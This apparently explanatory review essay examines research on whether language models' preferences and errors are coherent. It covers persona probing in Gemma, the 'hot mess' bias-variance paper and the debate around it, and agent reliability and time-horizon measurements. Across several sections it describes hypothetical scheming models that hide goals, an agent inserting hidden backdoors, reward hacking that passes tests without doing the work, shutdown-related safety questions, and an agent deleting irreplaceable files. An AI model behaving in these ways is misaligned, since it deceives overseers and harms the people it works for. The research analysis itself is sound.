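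The researchers had Gemma choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000. They fitted separate utilities for the default assistant and for six characters: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has an inner life, and a sadist called Damien Kross. The slacker liked being asked whether sharks are mammals, and the mathematician disliked writing a scene for a romantic comedy. The utilities of any two characters correlated at 0.51 or less, and the sadist's correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The researchers chose characters whose preferences differed, so a more ordinary change of role would probably change the utilities less. Adding the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the default ranking (correlation 0.975).

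To look for something the characters share, they trained a linear probe to predict the assistant's utilities from Gemma's activations, then applied it while Gemma played the other characters. The probe's predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at 0.24. If the probe could detect only what the assistant likes, that correlation should have been slightly negative, as it is for the assistant's own utilities. For every pair of characters, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the similarity between their utilities would suggest.

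Gemma therefore seems to reuse part of the same internal scale for whichever character it plays, while each character ranks different tasks highest. Pushing activations along the assistant's direction changed every character's choices. On average, the targeted task's share of choices rose from about 5% when the researchers pushed against the direction to 95% when they pushed towards it. They could make the sadist choose harmless tasks, so the direction doesn't simply make Gemma follow its character prompt more closely.

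The sharing is only partial. Among characters other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the character it was meant to predict.

In the larger Qwen3.5 122B, Gilg and colleagues found almost no shared preference information between the default assistant and a sadist character created by further training (correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other). They suggest that smaller models may fit different characters' preferences into a shared space, while larger ones keep them more separate. If so, a larger model could have a more consistent ranking as an assistant and also be able to switch to a very different one. But the Qwen experiment also differed in architecture and in creating the character by training instead of a prompt. Characters created by training did share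 preference information in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the suggestion about size, but their training differed from the sadist's.

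## The 2026 finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks

Most of the experiments so far gave models choices that have no right answer. Hägele and colleagues gave models tasks with right answers, ran each task about 30 times, and checked whether the models failed in the same way each time. They released their paper in January 2026, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted it.

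### The survey behind the hypothesis

The hypothesis behind the paper comes from Sohl-Dickstein's March 2023 essay. People seem to be the smartest animals, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. He proposed that more intelligent agents in general tend to be more of a "hot mess".

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them compiled a list of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five scientists ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six different scientists ranked it by coherence, meaning how well one fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

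Entities that ranked higher on intelligence ranked lower on coherence, whether they were living creatures, organisations or machine-learning models. The scientists also considered machine-learning models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The scientists ranked intelligence similarly but often ranked coherence very differently, so they may have understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand less of what it does. He calls the survey a pilot experiment. Because it records what 11 people thought in 2023, it is useful for suggesting a hypothesis but is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true.

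A footnote in the essay restates the hypothesis in measurable terms. When a very capable AI does something its makers don't want, either it reliably does the same wrong thing, which statisticians call bias, or its behaviour is unpredictable, which they call variance.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose someone weighs 70 kg, and a bathroom scale shows 72 kg one morning and 76 kg the next. The squared errors are 4 and 36, so the average squared error is 20. The average reading is 74, which is 4 too high, so the squared bias is 16. Each reading is 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4. The two parts always add up to the whole:

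error = bias² + variance

Machine-learning researchers often calculate these quantities over several models that differ only in the randomness of their training, but Hägele and colleagues calculated them over repeated runs of one trained model. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, the model's mistakes have no consistent direction.

The Brier score represents each answer to a multiple-choice question as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, then measures the squared distance between that list and the correct one. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability q and otherwise answers correctly. If we leave out the options it never picks, the correct list is (1, 0) and the model's average list is (1 − q, q).

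1. The average differs from the correct list by q in both places, so the squared bias is q² + q² = 2q².
2. A correct answer lies at a squared distance of 2q² from the average, and a wrong one at 2(1 − q)². Weighting these by how often they occur gives a variance of (1 − q) × 2q² + q × 2(1 − q)², which simplifies to 2q(1 − q).
3. The total error is 2q² + 2q(1 − q) = 2q, so the error-incoherence is 2q(1 − q) / 2q = 1 − q.

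| Chance of the wrong answer (q) | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

On a single question, error-incoherence rises as the model gets better. The models in the first and last rows both give their usual answer nine times out of ten and have the same variance, but one is usually wrong and scores 0.1, while the other is usually right and scores 0.9. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 0.5, which is lower than the score of the model that is usually right.

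The researchers defined error-incoherence this way to study what a model's failures look like, separately from how often it fails. A model that is right nine times out of ten has no consistent tendency towards the wrong answer, and its few errors are lapses. But under this definition, error-incoherence can rise because bias falls, even if the model's answers vary as much as before.

### Pooling many questions

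The researchers score a whole exam by dividing the total variance across all questions by the total error. Suppose a weak model is always wrong on five questions out of ten and wrong half the time on the other five. Its variance is 2.5 and its error is 15, so its error-incoherence is 0.17. A stronger model is also wrong half the time on the second five, but it always gets four of the first five right and always gets the other one wrong. Its variance is still 2.5 but its error is 7, so its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.36.

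Improvement can also lower the pooled figure. If the weak model instead learned to answer the second five questions reliably but kept failing the first five, all its remaining errors would be consistent and its error-incoherence would be 0. Whether error-incoherence rises or falls as models improve therefore depends on which errors disappear first, and only an experiment can show that.

### Models and tasks

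The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. All of them can reason before answering, and the three proprietary ones were frontier models in summer 2025, when the team did the work.

The two multiple-choice exams were GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The team took 100 questions from each subject. The model answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. The main exam results for the proprietary models come from a version in which the model gives a probability for every option instead of a letter. A model that is unsure can then give the same hedged answer every time, which should lower its error-incoherence. The version with letters showed the same patterns.

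The third test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software. The model works as an agent, running commands and editing files until it submits a repair, which automated tests then check. The researchers ran each task 30 times and split the error on each automated test into bias and variance. If a test passes in 24 of 30 runs, the error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

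The last set consisted of safety questions, such as whether the model would agree to be shut down or to have its training goals changed. Error here meant departing from the answer labeled safe in the question set. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

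### Errors on longer tasks

The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model used on them. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning on both exams. It also rose with length on SWE-bench, whether they measured length by the number of actions, all the text the model produced or its reasoning alone. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. In a later reply to critics, Sohl-Dickstein describes the link as "extremely robust".

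The way error-incoherence is calculated doesn't easily explain this result. Models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, and on a single question lower accuracy means lower error-incoherence, so we might expect error-incoherence to fall as reasoning gets longer. Variance and bias also both grew in absolute terms, but variance grew more steeply.

Mistakes in the answer keys, which the researchers assume don't exist, could account for some of the trend. If the key to an easy question is wrong, a good model will give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong, which counts as bias. On the easy part of an exam, where the model makes few mistakes of its own, such questions would make up a large share of the errors and lower the error-incoherence.

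The researchers used the safety questions for a check that needs no answer key. They removed the options and let the models answer in their own words. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the 30 answers to a question lay from their average. With few exceptions, the answers were more spread out on questions where the models reasoned for longer. The multiple-choice results for these questions are noisier, and the paper plots only the question sets that showed a noticeable trend.

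### Longer and shorter runs on the same question

The researchers controlled for question difficulty by splitting each model's runs on the same question at the median length and comparing the longer half with the shorter half. On GPQA, accuracy was almost the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

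Because accuracy hardly changed, fewer errors can't explain the longer runs' higher error-incoherence. The errors must be distributed differently. Suppose that in its shorter runs a model always gets one question right and always gets another wrong, while in its longer runs it gets each right half the time. Accuracy is 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

The comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that on many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can support more. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. A model may also reason for longer on runs where it happens to be unsure. Either way, an unusually long run is a reason to expect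 a less predictable error.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance accumulates over a run. A small random difference early on changes everything after it, and the runs drift apart unless something corrects the difference. They didn't test this explanation.

### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but rose on the hardest.

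This happened because bias fell at about the same rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Suppose a small model's error is 0.6 squared bias and 0.4 variance, and a larger model's is 0.3 of each. The larger model has less of both, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

The pattern on GPQA was the same. The team also tested two older open model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, which don't reason unless the prompt tells them to. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Both families sometimes gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The researchers scored those answers as equal probabilities for every option, which adds noise to the comparison. For Qwen3, the amount of reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

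In October 2026, Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data from these three families and found that the larger models were more consistent by every other measure they tried. They used four:

- how widely a model's answers to a question are spread, measured by their entropy
- how often two runs on the same question disagree
- how often a run differs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

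On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

Graham and colleagues trace the disagreement to the scoring formula. The paper's main results don't use the Brier score but a logarithmic one, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave the right answer. When the model answers with a single letter, this version is close to

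error-incoherence ≈ (runs that differ from the model's usual answer) / (runs that are wrong)

If the usual answer is correct, the two counts are the same and the result is about 1, no matter how rarely the model makes an error. Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers and scored them with the original code. The table shows these sets and their scores, alongside the Brier version.

| Correct answers | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Logarithmic version | Brier version |
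|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

When a larger model no longer fails some questions that smaller models always fail, the denominator shrinks and the ratio goes up, even if the larger model also changes its answer less often. Graham and colleagues say this alone could produce the trend with model size.

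Larger models vary less, but variation makes up a larger share of the error they still make on hard questions. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answer needs to know that the variation is smaller. The share matters for predicting what the model's remaining failures will look like, which the original paper set out to do, but it is not evidence that models behave more erratically as they grow.

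The reanalysis covers model size but not task length. The growth of variance on longer tasks doesn't depend on the ratio, so this criticism doesn't affect the paper's main finding.

### Small models that imitate an optimizer

Exam questions provide little evidence about whether a model can work towards a goal over many steps. To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers trained small models from scratch to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

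The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. A hand-written program started from 20,000 random places and took 4,096 steps of fixed length downhill from each. The models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, writing out the numbers digit by digit as a language model writes words. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points, beginning each step where the last one had ended.

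Bias here is the distance from the bottom of the bowl to the model's average finishing point, and variance is how widely the finishing points are scattered around that average. Larger models got closer to the bottom. Bias fell much faster than variance as models grew, so error-incoherence rose with model size. It also rose with the number of steps in models of every size. The researchers conclude that models learn what to aim for sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

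This is the paper's most direct evidence about pursuing a goal, but there are two reasons for caution. The models always chose their most likely output, so the variance comes from different starting points, not from repeated runs of the same task. Also, a program that takes fixed-length steps can't settle at the bottom of a bowl. It keeps stepping over the lowest point, so even a perfect imitation of it would end up scattered around the bottom with almost no bias. Error-incoherence should therefore approach 1 as the imitation approaches perfection. How much this affects the result depends on how close the largest models came to perfect imitation.

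Sohl-Dickstein says the paper compares intelligence with incoherence in three settings, and that two of them, the survey and the optimizer, show a clear positive link. The results from the third, the exams, are mixed. But the exams should count most, because they are the only setting that measures real language models. He describes the relationship as complex, and says that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed set of tasks.

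### Thinking budgets and averaging

On GPQA, a larger thinking budget made every model more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence in all except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the rise in error-incoherence on runs that happened to be longer than usual for a question.

The researchers think that bigger reasoning budgets help because they give the model more chance to notice a mistake and go back. As a rough check, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning, since models often write this when they reconsider. The count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when the count was higher, so this check doesn't support the explanation.

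Averaging several runs reduces incoherence more predictably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. As expected in theory, averaging E runs divided the variance by E and did not change the bias. For the model that is wrong 10% of the time, with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18, averaging nine runs cuts the variance to 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5.

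A user can average several exam answers, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a database can't average that action with eight others. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to help as well.

### Wrong targets and open-ended goals

Calculating bias requires knowing the right answer, so the method suits exams, automated tests and mathematical functions. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that it provides much less evidence about open-ended or hidden goals.

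It also takes for granted that the right answer is what the developers trained the model to produce. The paper divides bias into two parts:

bias = (average departure from the training objective) + (departure of the training objective from what the developers wanted)

Suppose a company wants working software but rewards a model in training for passing tests, and the model learns to write code that detects the tests and passes them without doing the job. If the model did this every time, there would be no variance, and the second part of the bias would account for the whole failure.

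The researchers think this second part of the bias was negligible in their tasks. They expect it to dominate where the reward is badly chosen, because greater capability reduces the variance and the first part of the bias but doesn't correct the reward. They conclude that future accidents may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, and that research on badly specified rewards becomes relatively more important. Critics dispute whether we can infer anything about goals from variable errors.

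### Measurements on newer models

Researchers have since used other methods to measure the consistency of models released after summer 2025. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that, with every model tested, agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time. The newest models were not reliably more consistent across the paper's two benchmarks. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. These results fit Hägele and colleagues' conclusion that capability alone doesn't remove variation, but they don't show how much of the agents' error comes from that variation.

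Two other papers conclude that most failures are consistent. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, has two versions of the documents for every question. When a Gemini model got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

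The ratios don't establish this, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and flips a coin on the rest. After an error on one version of a question, the chance of an error on the second version is 50%. After a correct answer it is only 2.6%, because most correct answers are to easy questions. The ratio is 19, higher than any in the paper, although all the model's errors are due to chance.

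The evidence from programming is stronger. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For most tasks, either all five runs succeeded or none did. The table shows how many of each model's 250 runs succeeded, and what share of its failed runs came from tasks where it submitted a repair every time and none worked.

| Model | Average steps per run | Successful runs | Failures from tasks with five failed repairs |
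|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.5 | 44% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6 | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3 | 65% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5 | 50% | 16% |

These figures limit how high error-incoherence can be. GPT-5 failed 19 tasks on all five runs, which accounts for 95 of its 139 failed runs. Even if the other 44 were spread as evenly as possible over the remaining 31 tasks, variance would make up only about 22% of its error, counting each task as passed or failed. The same calculation gives at most about 20% for Claude and 10% for Llama. Most of the three models' error was therefore consistent at the level of whole tasks. Hägele and colleagues scored individual automated tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Mehta's results are evidence against the broad claim that variance dominates failures on long tasks.

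A model can fail a task every time without making the same mistake each time. Mehta reports that a model's five failed repairs for the same task resembled one another much more than repairs for different tasks did, and concludes that the model repeats the same misreading. But any two attempts to fix the same fault will touch the same code and look alike, so this comparison can't show that the mistakes were identical.

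The trend with length also appears in Mehta's data. Combinations of model and task with shorter runs were more likely to result in five submitted repairs that all failed (r = −0.26). Some of this may reflect differences between the models, since GPT-5 and Llama 4 took the fewest steps and had the largest shares of consistent failures. Gemini took the most steps and had the smallest share, partly because it often ran out of steps without submitting anything.

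## Whether inconsistent errors show the absence of a stable goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. Their data are mostly wrong exam answers and failed software tests, so they are inferring the absence of a stable goal from variation in errors. The LessWrong user RobertM disputed that inference in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. Sohl-Dickstein replied at length, and other readers joined the discussion.

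### Rare errors and varied errors

RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is almost 1, even though it makes hardly any errors. RobertM asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals against their interests.

Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position. If such a model ever pursued a goal that its training hadn't taught it, he expects the goal would differ between runs and over time. He makes an exception for bad goals that developers trained into the model directly.

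Outcomes can vary even when the goal stays the same, contrary to the reply's assumption. Suppose a coding agent's goal is to put a hidden backdoor into every program it writes, but it finds a safe opportunity in only one run out of ten. The agent will fail a test for backdoors on 10% of runs. The squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.9, even though the agent has the same goal on every run.

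Another commenter points out that varied behaviour can also be the best way to reach a goal. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will soon start losing, so a good player mixes the three moves at random. This doesn't explain the exam results, because mixing answers doesn't help when only one of them is right. But in other settings, especially against an opponent, variation may be a sign of skill.

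### Lack of ability and wrong aims

Bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong aim. RobertM makes this point about the small models that imitated an optimizer. The smallest ones finished far from the minimum because they couldn't follow the optimizer's steps, and nobody would call them misaligned. RobertM concludes that the experiment provides almost no evidence about superintelligent systems. Sohl-Dickstein finds the distinction between ability and propensity confusing, since a propensity is just a tendency to behave in some way, and a lack of ability can cause one.

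Consistent errors can come from ignorance or from a wrong goal, and the two causes lead to different predictions. A model might always give the wrong boiling point for a liquid. If it learned the wrong number, it will stop once someone corrects it, but if it is trying to mislead people, it will look for another way to do so. Both errors count as pure bias. Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but most of the bias on a science exam probably comes from ignorance.

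A commenter who defends the paper has a better argument for its relevance. Many people who worry about AI risk expect a model's abilities to carry over to new situations better than the aims its developers trained into it. Such a model would competently do the wrong thing, so its failures would be consistent. The commenter's example is an agent in a platform game that learned to move right instead of going for the coin. If aims carry over as well as abilities do, the remaining errors should look more random. On this view, low bias and high variance are evidence against the worry, though the commenter doesn't know how strong.

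The argument works only if the test distinguishes the intended aim from the wrong one. When the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that just runs right collects it every time and makes no errors. Its wrong aim shows up as bias only when someone moves the coin. Most exam questions are like the level with the coin at the right-hand end, because a model that wants to help people and a model that wants to win their trust for some other purpose both have a reason to answer correctly.

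### Models that hide their goals

RobertM also objects that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers, models that hide a goal and behave well until they can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its makers don't want, so its failures would show up as bias. RobertM says in a reply to another commenter that schemers would look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers were measuring them.

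The two describe different moments. Once a schemer acts on its goal at every opportunity, its failures are consistent, as Sohl-Dickstein says. During an exam it has no reason to fail on purpose, so its errors there are real mistakes, which can vary as much as any other model's. We would expect a schemer to get the same exam results as an equally able model with good intentions.

The safety questions are more informative because they ask about goals directly. Sonnet 4 switched repeatedly between two answers to a question about being disconnected. A model that had a strong preference to keep running, and stated it openly, would give the same answer each time. A competent schemer would also be consistent, because it would always give the reassuring answer. The switching is evidence against both possibilities in Sonnet 4, but only weak evidence, because the researchers picked this question as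 an example of high variance.

### Model size and longer tasks

According to RobertM, error-incoherence stayed flat or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, it fell in four of the five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise. RobertM originally claimed that incoherence fell in almost every experiment, but withdrew this after a commenter pointed to mixed results. On one set of safety questions, for example, Claude Opus 4 was more incoherent than the smaller Sonnet 4.

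Sohl-Dickstein concludes that the relationship between model size and incoherence is complex, which is close to RobertM's view. Sohl-Dickstein's forecast depends more on task length. Errors are less consistent on longer tasks, and smarter models will take on more complex tasks, so he expects their errors to become more incoherent overall.

One result supports him. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length of reasoning, even though the larger ones made fewer errors. But a task that is long and difficult for one generation of models may be routine for the next. If variance comes from difficulty rather than length, error-incoherence could stay about the same as models and their tasks grow together. Comparing successive models on tasks that are equally hard for each would help settle this.

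One commenter considers the link between longer tasks and error-incoherence trivially obvious. In the commenter's view, harder tasks cause more mistakes and nothing suggests that they cause more misalignment, so mistakes must make up a larger share of the error. Hägele and colleagues themselves call it "perhaps unsurprising" that error-incoherence is higher on more complex tasks.

Many mistakes don't vary from run to run, although the commenter assumes they do. A model with a false belief may get the same question wrong every time. Harder questions could have exposed more false beliefs and lowered error-incoherence, so the result wasn't guaranteed. RobertM accepts that the paper could have honestly reported a finding about task length.

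The comment does show why the finding is weak evidence about goals. Suppose a model sabotages every task to the same degree, which contributes 0.02 to the squared bias. Its random mistakes contribute a variance of 0.02 on short tasks and 0.18 on long ones. Error-incoherence then rises from 0.5 on short tasks to 0.9 on long ones, even though the amount of sabotage is the same.

### Optimizers as a "measure zero" set

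Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning it moves from one state to the next according to a rule, possibly with some randomness. They point out that systems that optimize a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A dynamical system chosen at random would have zero probability of being an optimizer, just as a dart thrown at random at a square has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

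RobertM answers with an argument quoted from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, that the systems able to produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers train a system towards useful behaviour rather than picking one at random.

Sohl-Dickstein agrees with Claude and says the point is that almost every interesting property, including optimizing, takes hard work to build into a system. RobertM replies to this weaker claim in the original critique, arguing that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that reliably solve difficult problems over long periods.

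The argument shows that a model is unlikely to become an optimizer by accident. It doesn't show that training a model to optimize is harder than training it to have the right goal, because systems with exactly the right goal also have measure zero. It also applies only to perfect optimizers. A dart thrown at random at a square one metre wide has zero chance of landing exactly on a line across the middle, but a 2% chance of landing within a centimetre of it. Similarly, systems that come close to optimizing may be rare, but they don't have measure zero, and one that came close to optimizing the wrong thing could be dangerous.

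### What training changes and what trends predict

Sohl-Dickstein thinks RobertM's point about the companies confuses the total error with how it divides into bias and variance. He says the companies try to reduce the total but put no meaningful pressure on the split. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of what they were trained to achieve, and he wants to know what their remaining failures will look like.

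Training can unintentionally change the split between bias and variance. A single mistake can ruin hours of work, so rewarding success on long tasks may reduce variance more than rewarding success on short ones. Some methods, such as those Jhaveri and colleagues list, also target consistency directly. If developers use these methods more, a trend seen in 2025 models may not continue.

Sohl-Dickstein trusts such trends more than RobertM does. Scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size and its error, often hold from toy systems to highly capable models, so he expects measurements of bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

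But scaling laws are trusted because they have predicted total error, and the split has been much less regular. On the hardest questions, it followed different trends in Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The toy optimizers showed a clearer trend, but only over about a hundredfold range of sizes. Even a reliable trend in exam errors would only predict errors on exams. Extending it to goals would require evidence that exam errors and goals are connected.

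### Incoherent but effective agents

An agent can become less coherent and more powerful at the same time. In a forum discussion of the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter gives the example of Google, which may be less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees but is far more capable. A commenter also argues that an agent can look less coherent while being more goal-directed, because it no longer reacts to each stimulus in a fixed way. Another suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is.

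Hägele and colleagues give an example of how an incoherent system can cause harm. An AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. This AI has a good goal but fails to carry it out. Their data fit this example better than the claim that inconsistent failures show the absence of a stable goal.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers accepted some of the criticism. In the first reply to RobertM, one of them proposed the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency" and listed two other kinds of coherence that they had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run resemble one another. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

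Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post accompanying the paper, calling parts of the post sloppy, and the team revised it. The original post said that making models larger doesn't imply "supercoherence". The new version says only that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. The team also added that the method can show little about open-ended or hidden goals. Both the paper and the post now use the term "error-incoherence".

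The new term makes clear that the measure covers a model's errors, not its behaviour in general. It doesn't justify inferring from inconsistent errors that a model has no stable goal, and the revised paper's conclusion still includes that inference.

### Three kinds of failure

One reader of the paper has proposed that error-incoherence mixes three kinds of failure. For example, an agent might delete a folder with the only copy of a company's accounts.

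- **Losing track:** the user warned the agent about the folder at the start, but after hours of other work the warning no longer affected what it did.
- **Failing to check:** nobody warned the agent, and it didn't open a note in the folder that would have told it.
- **Wrong values:** the agent knew what was in the folder and deleted it anyway, because it cared more about freeing disk space.

The proposal includes a way to tell these apart. Researchers would rerun the failed runs, repeating the warning just before the decision. If the agent now left the folder alone, it had originally lost track of the warning. In the remaining cases, they would prompt the agent to gather more information before acting. If it then found the note and stopped, it had originally failed to check. Failures that persisted after both changes would suggest wrong values. The reader expects losing track to be the most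 common kind of failure and to explain why errors vary more on longer tasks, but offers no data.

Not all three kinds of failure belong under variance, though. An agent that never checks, or one that consistently cares more about disk space, will delete the folder every time, which is bias. The first test also has a weakness. A warning just before the decision reminds the agent, but it also signals that the folder matters, so it might stop an agent that had remembered the original warning but given it little weight. Researchers could control for this by making the original warning equally emphatic in some runs.

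Even so, tests like these would provide more evidence about goals than splitting errors into bias and variance. They change what the agent knows when it acts and check whether its behaviour changes. If a reminder prevents most failures, the agent probably had an acceptable aim and lost track of it.

### Coherent preferences and inconsistent errors together

Preferences can become more coherent as models grow while errors become less consistent. Suppose a small model and a large one rank three outcomes in the same order. When choosing between two neighbouring outcomes, the small model picks the higher-ranked one 60% of the time, and the large model does so 90% of the time. Both models also attempt ten software tests. The small model always fails four of them and fails two others half the time. The large model has learned to pass those four but still fails the other two half the time.

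| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a preference cycle | 22% | 2% |
| Average number of failed tests | 5 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The large model has far fewer preference cycles but five times the error-incoherence. These results are compatible because the cycles come from choices between outcomes, while the errors come from attempts at a task. A model could also show the reverse pattern, giving the same wrong answer to an exam question every time but preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak.

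The two findings would be in tension if models failed because their preferences had changed. Suppose the large model failed a test on some runs because it preferred a broken program on those runs. Its errors would then be evidence of unstable preferences, and the preferences it stated right after failed runs should differ from those it stated right after successful ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that stated rankings barely changed after long programming work, which suggests that long work alone doesn't make them unstable. But they didn't compare successful and failed work, so a direct test would still be useful.

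## Whether capable agents keep to one aim through long tasks

An agent that keeps forgetting what it is doing can't finish a long task. AI companies are building models that finish increasingly long tasks, so it seems to follow that these models are getting better at keeping to one aim. RobertM made a similar argument in response to the "measure zero" argument.

A model can be good at long tasks without having any goal of its own. It can also keep to an assigned goal while leaning towards something else it learned in training. Researchers have studied competence, adherence to assigned goals and learned tendencies mostly in separate experiments.

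### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizons doubled about every 7 months, according to METR (2026). METR updated its results in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the improvement in some of them as exponential. The figures for long tasks are rough. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more,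 and had estimated the times for the rest.

A model's time horizon limits how often it can permanently lose track of its aim. A model with a 20-hour horizon completes half of its 20-hour tasks, so it can have permanently lost track in at most half of its attempts. If that were equally likely in every hour's worth of work, the chance per hour would be at most about 3.4%. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the same calculation gives a limit of 50%. The limit falls as horizons grow, but a model with a short horizon may keep to its aim just as well and fail for other reasons.

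A time horizon can also grow without any change in what a model aims at. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a job, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. So a small gain in accuracy, or in noticing mistakes, could produce a large gain in time horizon. METR's figures measure competence, which requires a steady aim among other things.

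### Completing a set task

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The model therefore gets a written aim at the start, and on software tasks it can often check its progress by running its code.

A model with a goal of its own would keep pursuing it after its instructions changed, and METR's tasks don't test for this. A model that spent a day removing a bug might do equally well if asked the next morning to put it back. It would then have kept to one aim within each task without having any aim that lasted across both.

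Models also do worse when success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Without a test to run, a model has to judge for itself whether it is still working toward its aim. But these failures could equally come from a lack of ability.

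### Pressure to abandon an assigned goal

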